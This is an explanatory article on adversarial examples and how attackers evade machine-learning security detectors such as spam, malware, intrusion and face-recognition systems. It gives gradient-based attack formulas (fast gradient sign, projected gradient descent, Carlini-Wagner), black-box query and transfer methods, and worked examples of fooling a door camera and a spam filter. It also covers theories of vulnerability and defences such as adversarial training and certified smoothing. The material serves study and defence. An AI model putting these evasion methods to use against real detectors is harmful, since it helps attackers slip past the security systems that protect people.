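# Adversarial examples and the evasion of AI security systems

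## How learned detectors decide, and what it means to evade one

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are images, such as a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon after a faint, calculated change to its pixels. The weakness matters most when models are used for security, because someone profits from their errors. Organisations use learned models to filter spam, flag malicious files, spot network intruders, stop fraudulent payments and match faces at a door. An evasion attack gets a malicious input past a trained detector already in use, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the data from which the detector learns.

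### From input to alarm

A learned detector is a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, "malicious" and "legitimate". Software first turns each input into a list of numbers called features. For an email, these might be counts of particular words, and for a photograph, they are usually the pixel values. The model combines the features into one score, and the system raises an alarm or blocks the input if the score is at or above a fixed value called the decision threshold.

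*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) represents an input's features as a vector x and its score as a function g(x). The detector labels the input malicious when g(x) is zero or more. The simplest scoring function is linear, g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant.

A hypothetical spam filter counts only the words "prize" (weight +2), "click" (+1) and "meeting" (−1), and blocks any message that scores 3 or more, which is equivalent to setting b to −3. A message with "prize" twice and "click" twice scores 6, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting" four times at the end, the score falls to 2 and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. The filter has applied its learned weights correctly, but the sender has worked out which words have negative weights.

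Other models are more complicated than a weighted sum. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units, so the effect of one feature on the score depends on the values of the others. An attacker can't identify the weak points by reading a list of weights, but can still find them by calculation.

The model is also rarely the whole defence. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe it as one component in a chain, with preprocessing before it and further analysis of its output after it. In a network intrusion detector, traffic that matches a known signature (a fixed pattern from an earlier attack) may take a separate path and never reach a learned model. Fooling a model in isolation is therefore weaker evidence that an attack would work in practice than getting past a complete product.

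### Learning from attacks, or from normal activity

How an attacker can evade a detector depends on how it was trained. Defenders usually collect malicious and legitimate samples, label them, and fit a model that separates the two groups. The model can do well on attacks that resemble its training samples, but those samples provide little evidence about inputs that resemble neither group, so its scores for such inputs may be almost anything. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary closely surrounds the known malicious samples. An attacker can evade it by changing malware so that it no longer resembles those samples, without making the malware resemble anything legitimate.

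An anomaly detector learns only what is normal for a user, machine or network, and raises an alarm when activity departs far enough from it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, noted that such a detector can catch insiders who abuse legitimate privileges and attacks that nobody has seen before, which would not appear in a list of known attacks. He also warned that an attacker might gradually train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

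An attacker without access to that learning process is left with a mimicry attack, which makes malicious activity look like the activity the detector has learned as normal. This is harder than just not looking like malware, and Biggio and colleagues note that it may sometimes be impossible, because a malicious file or network packet must still contain a working exploit. They therefore suggest drawing the boundary more tightly around legitimate data, but add that this would probably cause more false alarms, which are the limiting factor for most detectors.

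### What a threshold costs

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which ten are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of those. The detector then raises about ten real alarms a day. How useful they are depends on the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
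| 1% | about 10,000 | about 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 10 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 10 | about 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |

Thus, 99.9% of the alarms are false even when a detector is 99% accurate on both malicious and benign inputs. People tend to overlook this because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the event is, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson introduces it with a medical example in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

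Stefan Axelsson's calculation for computer security assumed a small installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even with perfect detection, only about 2% of alarms are real if one harmless record in a thousand triggers a false alarm. The false alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be real. At that rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% only lowers the share of real alarms to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more to the operator than the detection rate.

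People's tolerance for false alarms is less certain. Axelsson set the limit at 50%, which he considered generous based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

Most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raise around one false alarm per hundred harmless events, and the rare exception reaches one per thousand, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), a review from the US Army Research Laboratory. Laboratory figures can also understate the share of alarms that would be false in practice, because researchers often test on data in which attacks are much more common than in real use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the base-rate fallacy among the pitfalls of evaluating security models. In its example,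 which has only a mild imbalance of one attack per hundred harmless events, a detector with 99% detection and a 1% false alarm rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones.

Defenders who cannot read 10,000 alarms a day raise the threshold. The table makes this choice look better than it is, because it holds detection at 99% throughout. In a real detector, the detection and false-alarm rates both come from the same scores, so a higher threshold also lets through attacks with middling scores. Raising the threshold also makes deliberate evasion easier. If the owner of the invented spam filter raises its threshold from 3 to 5 to spare some legitimate mail, the spammer needs to add only two words instead of four. An input can still look suspicious and get through, as long as its score stays below the level at which the defender has the capacity to respond.

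*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that attackers issue through tools already present on the victim's machine. It raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate. They still recommended keeping the alarms and having human analysts review them, because reducing the false alarm rate risks missing real attacks. This advice is sound where there are enough analysts, which depends as much on the volume of events as on the quality of the model.

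### What the attacker wants and knows

The term "adversarial example" first referred to images with changes too small for a person to notice. Ian Goodfellow, who coined it, now prefers the broader sense given at the start of this section. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he stresses that the change need not be small and that there need not be a clean original. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, an odd setting he sought out to confuse a vision model. He argues that a model's output should be judged against the truth about the input, not against what a human viewer sees, because people make mistakes too. He also counts attempts that fail to fool the model, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

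The broader sense suits security better. A spammer needs the message to still sell, and a malware author needs the program to still run, but neither gains anything from an invisible change in itself. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call the belief that adversarial examples should be minimal changes the main misconception about evasion. The smallest change that works leaves the input just across the boundary, where a slight adjustment of the threshold would catch it. A sensible attacker therefore pushes the score as far toward benign as practical limits allow.

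An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a secure building with face recognition at the entrance. Being mistaken for another stranger doesn't help him, because the system only admits people with access. The distinction disappears for a detector with only two classes, because the only error it can make on a malicious file is to classify it as legitimate.

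Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its learned parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Most real situations fall somewhere in between, and Goodfellow complains that researchers use "black box" inconsistently. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker ever knows nothing. An attacker needs at least a rough idea of which kind of feature counts, since adding code that never executes to a malicious program will achieve nothing against a detector that monitors what programs do when they run. An attacker may also get less feedback than the usual black-box definition allows. Apruzzese and colleagues describe "invisible" systems, whose effects an outsider may see late or mixed with the effects of other systems, so that the outsider cannot tell whether an attempt failed or why. White-box tests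 are still useful for measuring the worst case, but they are a poor guide to what a typical criminal will manage.

An adversarial example built against one model often fools another. This property, called transfer, gives black-box attackers a large advantage, because they can train a substitute model on similar data, attack it for as long as they like, and send only the finished example to the real target.

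Evasion is calculated in feature space, the numbers that a model receives. Attackers work in problem space, the real files, packets, pages or objects from which software computes those numbers. The two nearly coincide for digital images, because the pixels are the features. For other inputs, the calculation may call for numbers that no working file produces. In a PDF, for example, adding an embedded object is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so an attacker can raise object counts but not lower them. Some features are also hard to convert back into a file. Biggio and colleagues mention n-grams, which are counts of short overlapping sequences, so changing one byte alters several counts at once.

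### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli date the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past linear filters while keeping the message readable. Spammers did much the same, misspelling suspicious words and inserting harmless ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside images. Defenders responded with software that reads text from images, and the spammers then added noise to the images.

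For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious samples past a nonlinear version. Biggio and Roli attribute this to the attack, which suited linear models and was too simple to work against nonlinear ones.

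Biggio and colleagues published a stronger method the same year. It follows the gradient, the list of numbers that gives how much the score changes when each feature changes slightly, and moves the input step by step towards a lower score. They tried it on PDF detectors that counted about 100 kinds of keyword. They trained and tested the detectors on a pool of 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and set the threshold at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The simulated attacker could only add keywords. Against a linear model, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection. An attacker without access to the model, who trained a substitute on just 100 files labelled by the target, did only slightly worse.

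The neural networks in the experiment at first seemed much more robust, because their score was nearly flat over wide regions and the method had no slope to follow. Adding a mimicry term, which pulls the input towards known legitimate files, made the attack work again. The networks had seemed robust only because the first attack was unsuited to them, and people testing defences often make this mistake. The threshold was not especially lenient to attackers either. In the million-event example, a rate of 0.5% would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day, and a defender who had to reduce that number would have made evasion even easier. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

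In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected visible changes to the objects or the background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. They produced such an image for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and in one set of examples the network classified all the altered pictures as "ostrich". Many of the images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate pictures, so overfitting to one training set could not be the whole explanation.

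OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described adversarial examples to a general audience as "like optical illusions for machines". Steele (2015), in the Cornell University news release *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns*, had already reported that computers, "like humans, can be fooled by optical illusions". The pictures were patterns and noise that an evolutionary search had refined until a network recognised everyday objects in them with over 99% confidence.

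The comparison with optical illusions is partly right, since an illusion misleads most people who look at it and an adversarial image often misleads more than one network. But it also suggests that people and machines make similar mistakes, and the Cornell images are evidence against that because they were meaningless to human viewers. Only experiments that show people and machines the same pictures can settle how similar their mistakes are. The comparison is weaker still for a detector that adds up keyword counts in a PDF, because no person judges a document by those counts, so there is no human perception to compare with the machine's error.

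## Mathematical analysis of why small changes flip a decision

A hypothetical camera at a staff entrance checks whether each visitor is one particular employee. Its image has 10,000 grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The software computes a linear score, g(x) = w·x + b, and opens the door when the score is zero or more. Every weight in w is either +0.01 or −0.01. A stranger's picture scores −0.6, so the door stays shut.

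Suppose the stranger can change each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. One such change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the stranger brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, the 10,000 changes together raise the score by 1.0, from −0.6 to +0.4, and the door opens. If the stranger picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. Reaching zero would take a shift 60 times larger.

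*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the aligned shift is εmn. A random shift grows only with the square root of n, so the aligned shift is larger by a factor of about √n. That factor is 100 for the door camera and nearly 400 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel. A vision system can therefore cope with grainy pictures and still fail against a much fainter calculated change, so good results on noisy images are weak evidence of resistance to attack.

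### One step and many steps

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but it does have a gradient at every input. Attackers usually take the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss L(θ, x, y) for an input x with correct label y. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, leaves θ alone and changes x to raise the loss:

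x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss against the correct label, and backpropagates to get the gradient ∇ₓL, which has one number per pixel. The attacker then keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves each pixel up or down by ε accordingly. The change ε · sign(∇ₓL) is the perturbation, usually written δ. To reach a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label instead and subtracts the step to lower that loss.

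For the door camera, the signs of the gradient are the signs of the weights, so this method finds the most damaging change within the limit. The method is an approximation for a neural network because it treats the loss as linear from x to x′. If the slope changes along the way, a single large step can overshoot or go in a poor direction.

Kurakin and colleagues got better results by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this iterated form as projected gradient descent:

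xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which resets any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. If ε is 0.01, a pixel that started at 0.500 can go no higher than 0.510, however many steps push it up. The attacker may also start from several random points within ε of the original image and keep the best result.

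This search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The searches ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find a much higher loss. Their evidence comes only from the networks they tried, and they acknowledge that their searches could have missed an isolated, much higher peak.

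### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn the problem round. They fix the wrong label t that the attacker wants, and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the model labels x + δ as t, and every pixel stays between 0 and 1

The double bars mean the size of δ, which is commonly measured in three ways. The L∞ measure is the largest change to any one pixel, and the stranger at the door camera needs only 0.006 if all pixels change. The L2 measure is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the stranger needs 0.6. The L0 measure is the number of changed pixels, and the stranger needs 60 if each can go from black to white or back. The same attack can therefore seem tiny or large, depending on the measure.

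Standard search methods cannot handle the condition "the model labels x + δ as t" directly, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(highest score among the other labels − score of t, −κ)

The scores are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities. With κ set to zero, f is positive while any other label scores higher than t, and reaches zero when t's score matches the highest. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching t rather than keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search barely changes the image and fails. If c is too large, the search reaches t quickly but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeat the search, using binary search to find the smallest c that works.

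The method keeps the result a valid image in two ways. First, it writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w is the number that the search adjusts. This expression lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the search cannot produce an impossible brightness. Second, it rounds each pixel at the end to a whole number on the 0 to 255 scale. The changes are so small that rounding can undo the attack, in which case the method repairs it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

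The choice of penalty made a large difference. Of the seven compared, the worst was the ordinary training loss that earlier attacks had used, which needed changes about three times as large as the best. When a network is confident, that loss is almost flat around the original image. Its average slope there was about one millionth, against one half near the adversarial example, so no single value of c, the weight on the penalty, works along the whole path between them. The first attack on the neural PDF detectors described earlier failed for a similar reason. Computing the penalty from the network's raw scores avoids much of the problem.

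Raising κ above zero makes the search continue until t leads by a margin. This requires a larger change but makes the example more likely to fool a different model.

### Attacking a hidden model

All these methods need the gradient, which an outsider doesn't have. An outsider can instead craft the changes on a substitute model and transfer them to the target, and even a rough copy can be enough. In the door camera example, if the copy's weights have the right sign for 80% of the pixels, then 80% of the changes help and 20% hurt, so the score rises by 0.6, just enough to open the door. With 60% agreement the score rises by only 0.2, which is still 20 times the effect of a random change. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.03, 60% agreement is also enough to open the door.

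The other way is to estimate the gradient from repeated queries. If the system returns its score, the attacker can raise one pixel slightly, lower it again, and compare the two scores to estimate the gradient for that pixel. Estimating the full gradient for the door camera this way would take 20,000 queries, and a system that rounds its scores to two decimals would hide the effect of any single pixel. Attackers avoid both problems by changing all the pixels slightly at once in random directions, noting whether the score goes up or down, and averaging over many such changes.

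A system that returns only a decision reveals less. The attacker can still mix a rejected image with an accepted one and repeatedly halve the interval between them until the mixture is at the boundary. Small random changes to that mixture sometimes flip the decision, and the pattern of flips again reveals the gradient's direction. This takes more queries, and a defender who keeps logs may notice thousands of near-identical images.

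### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues offered their one-step method partly as evidence for a theory of why adversarial examples are so easy to find. They argued that deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed overfitting or extreme non-linearity. They said designers choose nearly linear components because these are easy to train. If the theory is right, a perturbation calculated from a linear approximation should work on real networks, and it does.

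The theory also predicts which models should resist adversarial examples. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a high score only to inputs near a stored centre, and its confidence falls with distance. On handwritten digits altered by the one-step method, an RBF network was wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. A more conventional network was wrong 89.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Averaging twelve networks still gave an error rate of 91.1%, which counts against the idea that the errors come from quirks of individual networks. A model trained to represent the digits themselves, as well as to label them, was wrong on 97.5% of altered images, which counts against the idea that such training prevents the errors.

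The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is partly aligned with the others'. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when an image fooled both a deep network and a simple linear one, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The rate was only 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function (RBF) network.

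Later measurements weaken the strict form of this theory. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that finds every border a straight line crosses. Original images and their one-step adversarial versions turned out to lie in different regions, with more borders between them than along a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

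That seems too strong. A line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, and Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's score rises almost in a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. If so, small contributions can still add up much as they do in the door camera. But Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image, which a single slope cannot explain.

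### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They call a feature useful if it tends to agree with the correct label. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has applied the worst permitted perturbation to each input:

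E[min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Two made-up measurements show how a feature can be useful without being robust. The first averages +0.02 for the employee and −0.02 for strangers, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and its sign is right 99.997% of the time. The second averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and its sign is right 84% of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.04 makes the first wrong almost every time but lowers the second's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. A model trained purely for accuracy will rely on the first.

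To test whether real networks do this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took a labelled photograph, for instance of a dog, and added a small perturbation that made a trained network classify it as something else, such as a cat. They stored the picture, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result from scratch, and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

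| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet (larger photographs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had been meaningless glitches in the first network, the new one would have learned nothing about real cats and scored about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. The version with random labels has a weakness, because a little information about the visible object can leak into the new labels. In the version with fixed labels, anything the network learned from visible shapes would have led it to the wrong answer, but it scored far above chance. This is the strongest experimental evidence for any of the explanations, because most people would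 have expected the prediction to fail.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also tests its explanation of why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. The researchers trained five kinds of network on a relabelled set of images made with one original network. The kinds that learned most from this set were also the kinds that adversarial examples from the original network fooled most often.

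The result shows that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples, but it doesn't rule out others. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other models and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Retraining a detector from a new random start might remove a bug, but if the training data is the same, the new model will probably pick up the same fragile features.

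It is also unclear what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than strange artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are real features at all. It assumes that a model should be able to learn good general representations from genuinely useful features alone, whereas the original experiments extracted the features from networks trained on labels. If this objection holds, the features are useful for one way of training a network and perhaps little else.

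### High-dimensional geometry

Perhaps small changes can flip the decisions of any classifier that makes occasional errors, and neither the model nor the data is at fault. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using data simple enough to analyse exactly. The task is to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points.

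An attack that could only move points along their own sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were on the sphere itself, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples exist only because they fall outside the kind of data the model has seen. The attack found no errors when Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions.

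They then proved a limit that holds for every model. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. It is 2.33 for p = 0.99, so in 500 dimensions, with a model that is right 99% of the time, a typical point is about 0.10 from one the model gets wrong. To double that distance, the model would have to cut its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

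Small changes can flip a decision because, in many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever equator you choose. Even if a model's errors were packed as tightly as possible around one pole, a patch covering 1% of the surface would reach almost to the equator, where most of the other points are. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained, including one with 29 million parameters and a much simpler one, came close to this limit.

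But real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit does not carry over to them. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images and is, on average, 6.59 away from a typical digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry alone would therefore allow a much more robust model than the one training produced.

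*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion more generally. It proves that if a class takes up enough of a sphere, nearly every point in it lies close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. It also covers the more realistic case of pixels between 0 and 1, but there the theorem gives no useful limit for large images when the attacker's budget applies to each pixel separately. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the result for the two spheres to other distributions, such as bell curves with a different spread in each direction. These theorems are sound, but they depend on how the data are distributed, which nobody can describe exactly for photographs or malware.

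The linear theory also explains why a single gradient step finds errors. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) notes that geometric arguments do not explain this, though they do explain why errors are close to almost every input. Geometric arguments have little to do with the PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues evaded, which had only about 100 features. The attacker could add as many keywords as he liked, so the change did not need to be small.

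### Accuracy against robustness

In the example with two measurements, a model that relies on the first is almost perfect until someone attacks it, and a model that relies on the second is right about 84% of the time with or without an attack. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a conflict between accuracy and robustness must arise in a simple setting, and linked it to the lower accuracy that other researchers had seen in networks trained for robustness. They also reported that the robust networks' internal representations matched human perception better.

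*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) makes the conflict easier to reason about by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error covers inputs that the model already gets wrong, and the boundary error covers inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push across. A designer can put more weight on the boundary error during training, which moves the boundary away from the data but usually increases the natural error. That increase is a serious problem in security, because one extra percentage point of errors on harmless inputs would add about 10,000 false alarms a day in the million-event network described earlier.

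Whether accuracy and robustness trade off depends on the data and on what the attacker may change. Ilyas and colleagues give an example of data that some classifier can separate with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness. On this data, ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while training against attacks finds one that is both accurate and robust.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points to a case in which higher accuracy on undisturbed inputs lowers accuracy on disturbed ones. With two classes, a disturbed input gets the right answer if the model was right and the disturbance changed nothing, or if the model was wrong and the disturbance flipped its answer. Suppose that disturbances leave only 40% of answers unchanged, whether right or wrong. A model with 60% accuracy is then right on 48% of disturbed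 inputs, and one with 90% accuracy on only 42%. This effect depends on noise sometimes correcting mistakes by accident, which an attacker who chooses the disturbance would avoid.

### Theoretical work of 2025 and 2026

Recent theory focuses less on the data and more on how networks store what they learn. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so it cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Three concepts in a plane, for example, fit best at angles of 120 degrees. Moving one unit towards the first concept then also moves half a unit away from each of the other two. An attacker can therefore weaken a concept without changing the evidence for it, by adding faint evidence for concepts whose directions partly oppose it.

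Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the amount of superposition in artificial settings and found that superposition alone was enough to make a network vulnerable. They present this as a complement to explanations based on data or architecture. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause. In small artificial networks, changing the superposition changed the robustness, and changing the robustness changed the superposition. In a real image network, ResNet18, they showed only that training for robustness changes the superposition. Their claim still lacks the evidence it most needs, which is that reducing superposition in a real network makes it more robust.

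*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also gives a geometric explanation, but one based on the model's concepts rather than the data. It considers the set of all inputs that a network would place in a category such as "cat", and attributes adversarial examples to that set having far too many dimensions. On this view, a lasting fix would have to shrink the set. The paper also reviews older theories and their difficulties, including Tanay and Griffin's idea that the decision boundary tilts, so that it runs close to the data in directions along which the data hardly vary.

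Mathematicians have also extended the proofs to more realistic networks. Much earlier work covered networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters, when their weights are random. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that the weakness is typical of convolutional networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so results about such networks show that the weakness can arise without bad data or bad training, but not how much training increases or reduces it.

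These explanations are compatible. A network could use fragile features, store them in overlapping directions and respond to them almost linearly at the same time. If so, it may be more useful to ask which of these properties a defender can change than to look for a single cause.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which can be very low even when the worst-case loss is very high. Gilmer and colleagues showed this by taking a network that made no errors anywhere on the two-spheres task and training it further. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had appeared.

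Adversarial training replaces the average loss with the average worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as all changes of at most ε per pixel, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which projected gradient descent solves approximately, and the outer minimisation is the defender's. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images using the current model, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and then attacks the next batch using the updated model.

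For a linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation moves the score the wrong way by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 for the door camera. Perturbations of this size therefore cannot change the decision if a stranger's picture scores below −1.0 and the employee's scores at least +1.0. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that training against the worst perturbation differs from the usual penalty on large weights, because the pressure on the weights fades once the model has a comfortable margin.

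Mądry and colleagues found that networks need to be considerably larger to learn this way, since a boundary that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that merely separates the classes. Their objective offers a limited guarantee, because if the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no attack within S can succeed. But projected gradient descent may not find the worst perturbation in S, so a low measured loss can mean either that the network is robust or that the search failed, and the training process does not distinguish between the two.

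### Certified robustness

A certificate proves that no perturbation below a stated size can change a particular decision. For the door camera, the distance from an image to the boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of w, which is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, so no change with a smaller L2 size can open the door. Neural networks are much harder to certify. By 2019, exact methods had not got beyond networks of about 100,000 units. Faster methods sometimes fail to certify a decision that is safe.

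Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They add random noise to the image many times, let the network classify each noisy copy, and return the label that wins the most votes. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, more than half, then no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the winner, where

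R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof bounds how quickly an attacker can reduce the winning label's share of the votes. Moving the image by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ. Among all networks that give the label a share p at the original image, the one that loses votes fastest is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's path. For that network, a move of length r leaves a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Any other network with the same p keeps at least this share. In the example, a move of 0.32 cuts the winner's share from 90% to 74% at worst, and a move of 0.64 cuts it to 50%. For the door camera, the formula gives exactly 0.6, the true distance. Cohen and colleagues also proved that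 nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote share alone.

Finding p exactly would take infinitely many noisy copies, so the software draws a sample and uses a cautious lower estimate of p. The certificate then holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Sampling also limits the radius. If σ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the lower estimate of p is 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies all agreeing, the radius rises only to about 1.9.

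Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and chose the best σ for each radius.

| L2 radius | Images correct and certified at that radius | Images correct without any attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

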